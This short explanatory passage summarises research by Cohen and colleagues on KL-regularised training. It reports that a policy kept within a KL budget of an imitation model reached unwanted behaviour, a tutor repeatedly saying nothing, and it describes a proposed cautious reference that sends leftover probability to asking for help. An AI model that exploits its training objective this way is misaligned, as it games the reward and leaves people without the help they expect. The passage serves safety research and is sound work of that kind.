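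A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference model produces it in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly saying nothing, so the policy was probably further from the human data than from the model that imitates it. In longer conversations, silent turns were about as frequent as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, although the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total KL, not the KL per token.

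Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious reference. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it, and assign the leftover probability to asking for help. If the true model of those people is among the plausible ones, an action they would never take has zero probability in the reference, so no policy with a finite KL from the reference can take it. Cohen and colleagues do not know of a practical way to train it.
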